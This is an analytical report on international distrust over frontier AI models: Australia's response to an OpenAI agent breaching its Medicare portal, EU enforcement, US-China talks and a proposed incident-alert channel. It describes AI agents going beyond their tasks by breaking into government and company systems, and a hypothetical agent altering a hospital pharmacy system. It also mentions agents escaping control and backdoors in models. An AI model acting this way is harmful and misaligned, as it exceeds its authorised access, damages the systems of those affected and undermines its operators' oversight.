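| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
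| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

After its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past agent runs. It discovered the breach only because of this review, and then waited about four weeks before telling Australia. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

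The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia first rated the incident as low-impact, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. On 18 September a ministerial aide asked whether OpenAI planned to report the breach publicly. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

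When Albanese announced the breach, he said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to Altman. Investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### The hearing in Sydney and the new Australian rules

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

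Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical staff, not ministers. He promised that OpenAI would in future tell those affected straight away, even with only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had told the New South Wales government about another hack the week before, within 48 hours.

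By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of its records for other incidents, using about 7,000 processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Even with all the records, the developer finds it slow and expensive to learn what its agents have done. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

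On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose findings it did not publish. Albanese said Australia would require AI companies to report such incidents and set up a regulator that could impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the inquiry they would welcome a duty to report.

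The recommendations are more cautious than Albanese's announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), they call for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting and to explore a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. They also include protection for companies that report incidents promptly. Without it, a company that found a breach nobody else had noticed might choose not to report it.

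OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the breach reportedly broke no existing law.

The Medicare breach added to existing disputes between Australia and the United States. The US government and American technology firms had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, and the Australian government had refused to exempt AI developers from copyright law. But Australian ministers' recorded complaints about the breach are against OpenAI, not the US government. Australia also still wants American AI companies to invest there, which gives both sides a reason to settle the matter. Albanese repeated his call for global standards after news that AI agents had also hacked US government websites, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack*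 (2026). Because the US government was now a victim of the same problem, it was probably harder to see the Medicare breach as an American act against Australia.

### Why a victim may blame the wrong party

Attribution, the work of finding out who was behind a cyberattack, was difficult long before AI because attackers hide their identities and route attacks through other people's computers.

Models remove some of the remaining clues to who ordered an attack. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools rather than its own malware, which investigators might have recognised from earlier attacks. An attack's speed may show that a model is carrying it out. At its peak, GTG-1002's campaign carried out several operations a second, far more than people could manage. But neither the speed nor the model's country of origin shows who gave the orders.

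Intent is even harder to establish. Kwon told the inquiry that an agent could do the same things by accident, as in Australia, or because someone had told it to. He also accepted that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Services Australia could check its own logs to see what the agent had done, but it depended largely on the company responsible to learn why.

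Australia had good reasons to accept OpenAI's explanation. The company had reported itself, the damage was small, and Australia and the United States are close allies. If the same agent had entered a Chinese government server and Chinese investigators had traced it to an American company, they could reasonably have suspected spying. The US government might have denied involvement in good faith, since even OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had later confirmed the intrusion, the denial would have looked like a lie.

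A government could make the opposite mistake and treat a deliberate attack as an accident. A state that ordered an attack could blame a faulty AI agent, and each real accident makes that excuse more believable.

None of these cases is known to have led to retaliation, so the risk that a state will retaliate in error is only an inference from them. States spy on one another all the time and rarely respond to it with force. A breach as small as the one in Australia would probably lead to a protest at most. The risk would be much greater if an agent disrupted a power grid, or got into a military network during a crisis, when a government might feel it had no time to investigate.

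In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement. That would help prevent automatic retaliation, but the person deciding would still need to know who had attacked. The same month, Bessent said the American-Chinese dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments have also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

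But a government can pass on only what it knows, and it often depends on companies for that information. OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended model behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

### How Mythos revived American interest in talks with China

The United States and China had discussed an emergency channel for AI before, with little success. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi appeared to support one in California in 2023, when the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. American officials went to follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about uncontrolled AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.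 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it not particularly interested. Officials later told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the Mythos model in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the channel before Trump's 2026 state visit to China. A senior official confirmed that the White House wanted a channel, though it had not decided on its form.

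The officials' explanation and the timing suggest that Mythos was an important cause. The planned visit also contributed, since the senior official described the leaders' meeting as an opportunity to begin the conversation.

The new interest was more in communication than in limits on models. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said before the visit that American policymakers showed "almost no support" for formal talks on AI governance because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, but Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

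Mythos may also have made China more aware of that lead. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the talks in Switzerland, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". A country that fears falling further behind has reason to negotiate, but also to reject limits that might make its rival's lead permanent. Remler urged American negotiators to be careful. In earlier talks on trade and cybersecurity, the United States had reached agreements with China that it later believed had put American companies at a disadvantage.

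## Which pairs of countries are most affected

Distrust over frontier models differs between rivals and trading partners. Rival states, most importantly the United States and China, fear that the other side will overtake or attack them. States that buy models from abroad fear that the supplier will withdraw access, misuse their data or dictate terms. The most important pair of this kind is the United States as supplier and the European Union as customer.

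### Seven pairs compared

The table compares seven pairs by whether both sides can build frontier models, whether either fears an attack, whether one can cut off the other, and what official restrictions or accusations exist. It lists the most affected pair first.

| Pair | Relationship | Who builds frontier models | Fear of attack | Power to cut off | Official restrictions or accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
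| US–China | Rivals | Both, though China trails by months | Yes, on both sides | US: chips and hosted models. China: critical minerals | US chip controls and distillation accusations; China's countercharge |
| US–EU | Supplier and customer | US only | Little | US: chips and hosted models. EU: chipmaking machines | Fable 5 order; EU demands for information; US tariff threats |
| China–EU | Supplier and customer | China only | Mostly of spying | China: hosted models and new versions, but not downloaded weights | European action against DeepSeek; EU requests to Chinese developers |
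| US–Australia | Supplier and customer | US only | Little, despite an accidental breach | US: chips and hosted models | Australian complaints about OpenAI's Medicare breach |
| US–Russia | Rivals | US only | Yes, but mostly over other weapons | US: already restricts chips | US chip controls; Russian proposals to restrict American models |
| US–India | Supplier and customer | US only | Little | US: chips and hosted models | Fable 5 order; a US limit on chip sales, never enforced |
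| China–India | Rivals | China only | Yes, but mostly over their border | China: hosted models and new versions, but not downloaded weights | Indian finance ministry's warning about DeepSeek and ChatGPT |

The United States and China are the most affected pair on every criterion. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief in Washington that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most mental work) will gain a decisive advantage. Neither government can tell exactly how close the other is. The essay warns that this uncertainty could lead one of them to consider a cyber or physical attack on the other's data centres. Beijing might also act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips for American models.

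The essay opposes American chip controls and offers no evidence that either government plans such an attack. Relations have since improved in one respect. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, as Treasury Secretary Bessent described in a report on the news site AsiaOne.

The United States and the EU come second because each has taken official steps that worry the other. China and the EU come third because several European authorities have acted against one Chinese model. But European companies can keep using Chinese model weights they have downloaded, so they have less to fear from a cut-off. Australia depends on American models about as much as Europe does, but its main complaint is against OpenAI, which has apologised.

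The United States and Russia are the hardest pair to rank. Their relations are worse than those of any pair ranked above them, except perhaps the United States and China, but frontier models have contributed little to this. The two pairs that include India come last because the official measures that affect them were brief, applied to many countries, or did not single out the other side's models.

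The same pair comes first however the criteria are weighted, but the rest of the order is a matter of judgement. If fear of attack mattered most, the United States and Russia would come second, and China and India third. If only the power to cut off access mattered, Europe, Australia and India would be about equal, since the Fable 5 order applied to all foreigners. The ranking is also biased towards pairs that argue in public, and a government that relies on the United States for its defence may prefer to complain in private.

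### The EU's new powers over developers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on "general-purpose AI" (roughly, foundation models). Every developer of such a model must document how it works, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training material. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers of models with "systemic risk" must also try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these extra duties.

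The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In some requests, the AI Office asked how developers protect their models and monitor them after release, and whether outsiders test them. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or joined informal talks with it.

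A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. But the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, and the AI Office can test a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they included leading developers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, which makes it harder to argue that the EU is singling out American ones.

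The power to test models matters because European officials previously had to rely on developers' goodwill. By the spring of 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AISI had already tested the model. OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model.

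The AI Office has since begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke into other companies' systems, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that it applies to models placed on the European market, while some of these agents were running in a developer's own tests.

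The EU depends on American suppliers despite its legal powers. A developer that dislikes an EU demand could delay a model's release in Europe or withhold it. European companies would lose a useful product, though the developer would also lose a large market.

### American objections to European rules

American officials have objected to European technology rules since early in Trump's second term. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could cripple the AI industry. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American technology and chips. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, SAP and Siemens among the possible targets.

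These threats came before the AI Office could enforce its rules and were mainly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, so they are weak evidence of a dispute over frontier models in particular. But the threat to restrict chips gave European governments a reason to fear retaliation if they enforced the AI Act strictly. The White House has not softened its position since. At November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of global regulation" of AI, according to *Trump: "Ci opponiamo a qualsiasi regolamentazione dell'AI"*, an article on the Italian news site Key4biz.

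Even a neutral rule will affect American companies most, because they make most of the strongest models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeded this threshold, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a much better model released in 2026, reached only about 60% of it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the presumption affects developers with plenty of chips more. American officials could see this as unfair, although the EU chose the threshold before Chinese developers had shown how much they could do with less computing power.

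### Restrictions on Chinese models in Europe and Asia

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its chatbot soon became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Authorities in several countries restricted the chatbot within weeks.

| Place | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
| Taiwan | Early 2025 | The government told public bodies not to use DeepSeek |
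| Australia | February 2025 | The government banned DeepSeek's products from its systems and devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the privacy regulator's advice, then resumed them in April |
| Germany | June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content |
| Czechia | July 2025 | The government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration |

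The Italian, South Korean and German authorities were mainly concerned with privacy, because DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China, where the government can demand access to them. DeepSeek made matters worse in Italy by replying that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. Taiwan, Australia and Czechia acted on security grounds. Taiwan has the most reason for concern, because Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

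Some of these measures are weak evidence of distrust of China in particular. Italy's authority had also temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 because of doubts about OpenAI's handling of personal data. None of the measures in the table covered Alibaba's Qwen models, which had been available for longer. The authorities seem to have reacted to one very popular app without having settled on a policy for all Chinese models.

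The privacy complaint also hardly applies to the weights, because a hospital that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers sends no patient records to China. The hospital might still worry that the developer hid a backdoor in the model or trained it to follow the Chinese government's line on politics. A backdoor would be hard to find even with the weights, because nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from billions of numbers. Users can retrain an open-weight model to change its political answers, but they may not notice every bias.

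Europeans mainly fear losing access to American models. Beijing cannot withdraw the copies of Chinese models already in Europe, so the main fear about those is that they will leak data or mislead users.

### India's search for access

India has a large software industry and many AI researchers, but no frontier developer. It most wants access to the leading countries' chips and models. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave about 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access to advanced American chips but limited sales to India and most other countries. The rule treated India less favourably than Japan or Britain, even though the United States calls India a strategic partner. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

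India also hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that AI should be widely shared. The summit's declaration included a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI resources, but the charter does not oblige any developer to supply a model. Four months after the summit, the Fable 5 order cut off Indian users along with everyone else.

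India has older reasons to distrust Chinese technology. After a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their disputed border in June 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because they might expose confidential government data. The warning applied to both American and Chinese tools, so it is weak evidence of a dispute between China and India over frontier models.

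The next day, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that DeepSeek's model would be hosted on Indian servers. Despite its border dispute with China, India was willing to use a Chinese model if the data stayed in India.

### Russia's claims and its reliance on others

Russia is a rival of the United States but does not compete at the frontier. President Vladimir Putin has still presented it as a leader. In November 2025 he said that leading countries were competing to have their own language models, according to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*. In 2026 he claimed that Russia had "global advantages" in AI and pointed to Russian companies working in many countries, the state news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта*.

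*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a small group of Russian developers led by Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS, all of which depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. Russia's first comprehensive law on foundation models took effect on 1 September 2026. It requires developers to meet conditions on Russian ownership, local data storage and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" in return for state support and possibly protected markets.

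*Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes two types of model under the law. A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company develops, fully controls and hosts in Russia. A "national" model must also come from a Russian company but may include foreign open-source components. The government can require state bodies and other sensitive sectors to use only these two types. The rules for these models take effect in March 2027, and existing systems have until September 2032 to comply if they keep their data in Russia.

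Russia's digital ministry also proposed allowing the government to ban or restrict foreign AI tools. A technology lawyer quoted in TRT World's *Russia eyes sweeping powers to restrict foreign AI tools* said the proposal would cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they send Russians' data to their developers abroad. He thought Russian organisations could safely run Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek on their own computers. The proposal seems to come from a broader draft that legislators replaced with a narrower bill in June, so it may not have become law in this form.

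The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) reports that Russia also hopes to sell its state-controlled approach to AI abroad. At the Shenzhen summit, Putin offered Asian countries Russian digital services and linked these services to technological sovereignty. Key4biz points out that Russia lacks the industrial capacity of the United States or China, and that working with Beijing could make Russia more dependent on Chinese technology.

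### AI at the Shenzhen meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Putin said afterwards that they had discussed threats from AI. ПРАЙМ's *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026) says in its headline that the leaders agreed on the safe use of AI, but Putin said only that everyone had broadly agreed that some uses of AI needed attention to prevent threats to security. *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Парламентская газета, gives a similar account.

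The leaders' joint declaration dealt with nuclear risks, fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and international courts. Neither The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) nor Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* mentions AI as part of the declaration. According to Key4biz, the leaders set out their views on AI mainly in speeches to the wider summit and in the separate meeting between Trump and Xi.

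AI was therefore probably discussed, but no known commitment followed. Putin had a reason to emphasise the discussion, since it made Russia look like an equal partner on a technology the other two countries dominate.

### Must other states choose between dependence and weakness?

A November 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues), argues that a country without frontier models has two bad choices. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier could copy its data, restrict its service, keep the best abilities for itself or impose worse terms of trade. If it limits its use of these models to avoid those risks, it could fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. The gap could grow quickly if frontier models helped to build their own successors.

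According to the memo, dependence on a foreign model is especially risky for governments because citizens cannot switch to another tax office the way a company can change supplier.

Seven months later, the Fable 5 order showed that the danger of dependence was real. But most countries can avoid an all-or-nothing choice between dependence and weaker AI by using open-weight models. Russia's law allows for this, and India considered doing it with DeepSeek. Open-weight models offer more security, but the best of them trail the leading closed models by several months.

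Abecassis and colleagues accept that open-weight models may be adequate for many commercial uses, but they give several reasons not to rely on them:

- Licences can limit what users may do. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses.
- Governments may stop developers from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough, which would let the gap with closed models grow.
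- Using weaker models makes the whole economy less efficient, while the leaders earn money to pay for further progress.

The licence problem seems the least serious. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and a developer would find it hard to enforce a stricter licence against a foreign defence ministry. A better objection is that Chinese companies could stop releasing open weights, and the countries that depend on those weights have no way to make them continue. That had not happened by July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The disadvantage of using weaker models depends on how far they are behind the strongest ones, and that gap appeared to be growing in late November.

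It also helps to use several suppliers, as Siemens and Renault do. A customer can use the strongest American model in normal times and keep a downloaded Chinese model for emergencies, when a temporary loss of capability would be acceptable. Public bodies may not have this option in countries that have banned DeepSeek's products from government systems.

These arrangements are less useful to armed forces, intelligence agencies and cyber defenders, for whom a lag of a few months matters most. They face a choice between dependence and weakness close to the one the memo describes.

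Open weights also leave a country dependent on whoever makes the chips. According to the memo, getting enough computing power in practice means using American-designed processors. This is a serious problem for Russia, which is subject to American chip controls. It would also affect the memo's proposed solution, in which these countries would build frontier models together, because that project would need a steady supply of the same chips.

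## Talks, incident alerts and the exchange of testing methods

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. These steps are modest because neither side has to limit its models or admit inspectors. As of early December 2026, neither government has explained how the warnings would work.

| Date and place | Event | American account | Chinese account |
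|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First formal talks on AI | Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China | Chinese officials objected to chip controls |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi meet | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi meet | No formal announcement of a dialogue | The leaders agreed to start an AI dialogue |
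| September 2026, New York and Washington | Trade talks, then Xi's visit | An incident channel, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to begin in November | An incident channel, and an AI dialogue that had already begun |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi meet | No major military operation without a person's involvement | AI should remain under human control |

### From Geneva to Lima

The Geneva talks on 14 May 2024 produced no joint statement or plan to work together. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with technical ministries in a supporting role. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included AI safety specialists. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing mainly wanted to use the talks to steady relations,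 as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks.

The Chinese and the Americans also disagreed about who should write global rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The Americans did not endorse that and avoided words such as "rules" and "standards".

Six months later, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first formal limit on AI set by the two countries' leaders, but it covered only one type of decision. After Trump returned to office, the two governments' negotiations on AI were mostly about chips.

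### How the dialogue restarted

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, soon after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both capitals. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Trump sounded less certain, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

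Bessent expected discussions on the protocol within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post by Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, held the first session about four months later, during their talks of 20 to 23 September. China's Commerce Ministry said they exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to meet again before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

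The US administration nevertheless called the November talks "inaugural", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The disagreement may only be about whether a conversation during trade talks counts as a round.

The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said the presidents had agreed to speak of "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*), and it kept using "artificial intelligence". The name itself matters little, but the two sides will need shared definitions before either can tell which events call for a warning.

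The two governments differ more in their stated aims. Bessent wants procedures for dealing with AI agents that escape control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. The Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as a path to AI "for good and for all" and again called for the UN to have a central role.

Putting AI into the trade negotiations helps because Bessent and He already meet regularly and report to their presidents. But it also ties the AI talks to unrelated disputes. The September package included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of a trade truce that was due to expire on 10 November. If the truce broke down, the AI talks could stop too.

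### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

China's public account is much more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. China has not contradicted Bessent's version or publicly accepted it.

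Bessent described two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an order, which the first rule would seem to forbid but the second might allow. Centrum.cz also asks whether it would be enough for a commander to approve an operation as a whole, or whether someone would have to approve each strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

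The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than the Lima statement, but it is a weaker commitment because one side's minister described it on television. It may be useful if it leads to more precise talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said China's armed forces had sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents, so waiting for a person would put them at a disadvantage. Liao also thought experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

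### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the round due in November took place, and there is no public sign that it produced anything. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* quoted Bessent in September as saying senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report written beforehand, gave the date as 27 November and said the two teams were still settling the agenda and participants.

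The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was probably not the promised round. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on a Chinese business news site, still described the next round as planned for November. The officials may have held the round without publicity or postponed it. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them another chance to announce a result.

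Relations over AI were poor at the time. On 12 November the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports. Four days later the United States issued its rule on rented chips. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry called that rule an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*.

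Chinese officials have reason to suspect that safety talks serve to contain China, because Bessent leads the American side and his department helped write the chip rule. The safety proposals may still be sincere, since a government can fear both an accident and a rival's progress. But a request for information about Chinese models will look suspicious when it comes from the department that decides how to slow their development.

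### How an incident channel would work

The White House announced the channel without giving a starting date, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. By mid-November, Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, but nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

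Existing hotlines between the United States and China would not work well for AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link between the two countries' armed forces requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The officials who answer may also not know enough to understand an AI incident. China has also left calls unanswered at tense moments, including after American aircraft bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

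#### What triggers an alert

Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel for sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, misbehaves or falls into the wrong hands. To qualify, an event must endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include criminals stealing the weights of a frontier model, or a hijacked system attacking vital services in several countries. Slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less accurate, would not count.

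By this definition, most of the best-known incidents would not have triggered an alert. OpenAI's agent did little damage in Australia's Medicare portal, so nobody needed an urgent, large-scale response. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group would not have qualified either, because Elmgren and Koh want governments to handle clearly hostile state acts through other channels. A narrow definition keeps accusations of spying out of the alert channel, but officials would get little practice using it if they had to wait for a disaster. Elmgren and Koh therefore also recommend regular exchanges in quiet periods, which might be suitable for discussing a small case like the Medicare breach.

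#### Who sends it, and who replies

Under one proposal, the State Department would send and receive messages for the United States, with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar system for nuclear risks. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. The proposal favours civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to be cut off in a political quarrel.

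A message would contain technical facts in an agreed format, but no intelligence or claims about who was to blame. The plan sets out three tiers of use, each with its own procedure. In every tier, the receiving side would at least need to confirm that someone able to understand the message had read it.

The dialogue is now run by different bodies from the proposed hosts. The Treasury leads the American side, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly criticised Commerce for not blacklisting a company tied to a suspected Chinese agent, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On the Chinese side, a vice premier leads the talks under a trade mechanism, the Foreign Ministry speaks about them, and the Cyberspace Administration has much of the expertise. Unless each government decides beforehand who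 may send a warning, its agencies could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about it.

Neither government has a well-developed system for collecting incident reports from companies. Elmgren and Koh would start building the alert channel anyway, because it will take time and costs little. That is reasonable if both sides understand that silence may only mean the other government does not know about an incident.

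The United States would probably send more alerts than China, because developers of hosted models can search their records, while the Chinese government may never learn what open-weight Chinese models have done on other people's computers. Even if both sides kept their word, American officials could feel that they were admitting more than China.

### A hypothetical alert about a hospital

Suppose an American company's AI agent is collecting public statistics on medicines when it breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, copies some files and changes a setting in the pharmacy's ordering system. Three days later the company notices, stops the agent and tells CAISI. US officials don't know whether the hospital has found the intrusion.

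A useful first alert could be short:

- when the agent entered the network and when the company stopped it
- which systems it reached and what it changed
- how the hospital can find and reverse the change
- what the company does not know yet
- whom the hospital's technicians can contact.

Sending the alert is risky for the sender. It would show what the agent can do and reveal a security flaw that Chinese intelligence could look for in American hospitals. China might publish the message as an admission of guilt or demand the company's full records, which could contain trade secrets and other customers' data. It might also suspect that the accident was a cover story for spying.

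If the US government says nothing, the pharmacy may order the wrong medicines. Chinese investigators may also trace the agent to the American company, which would make a late explanation much harder to believe.

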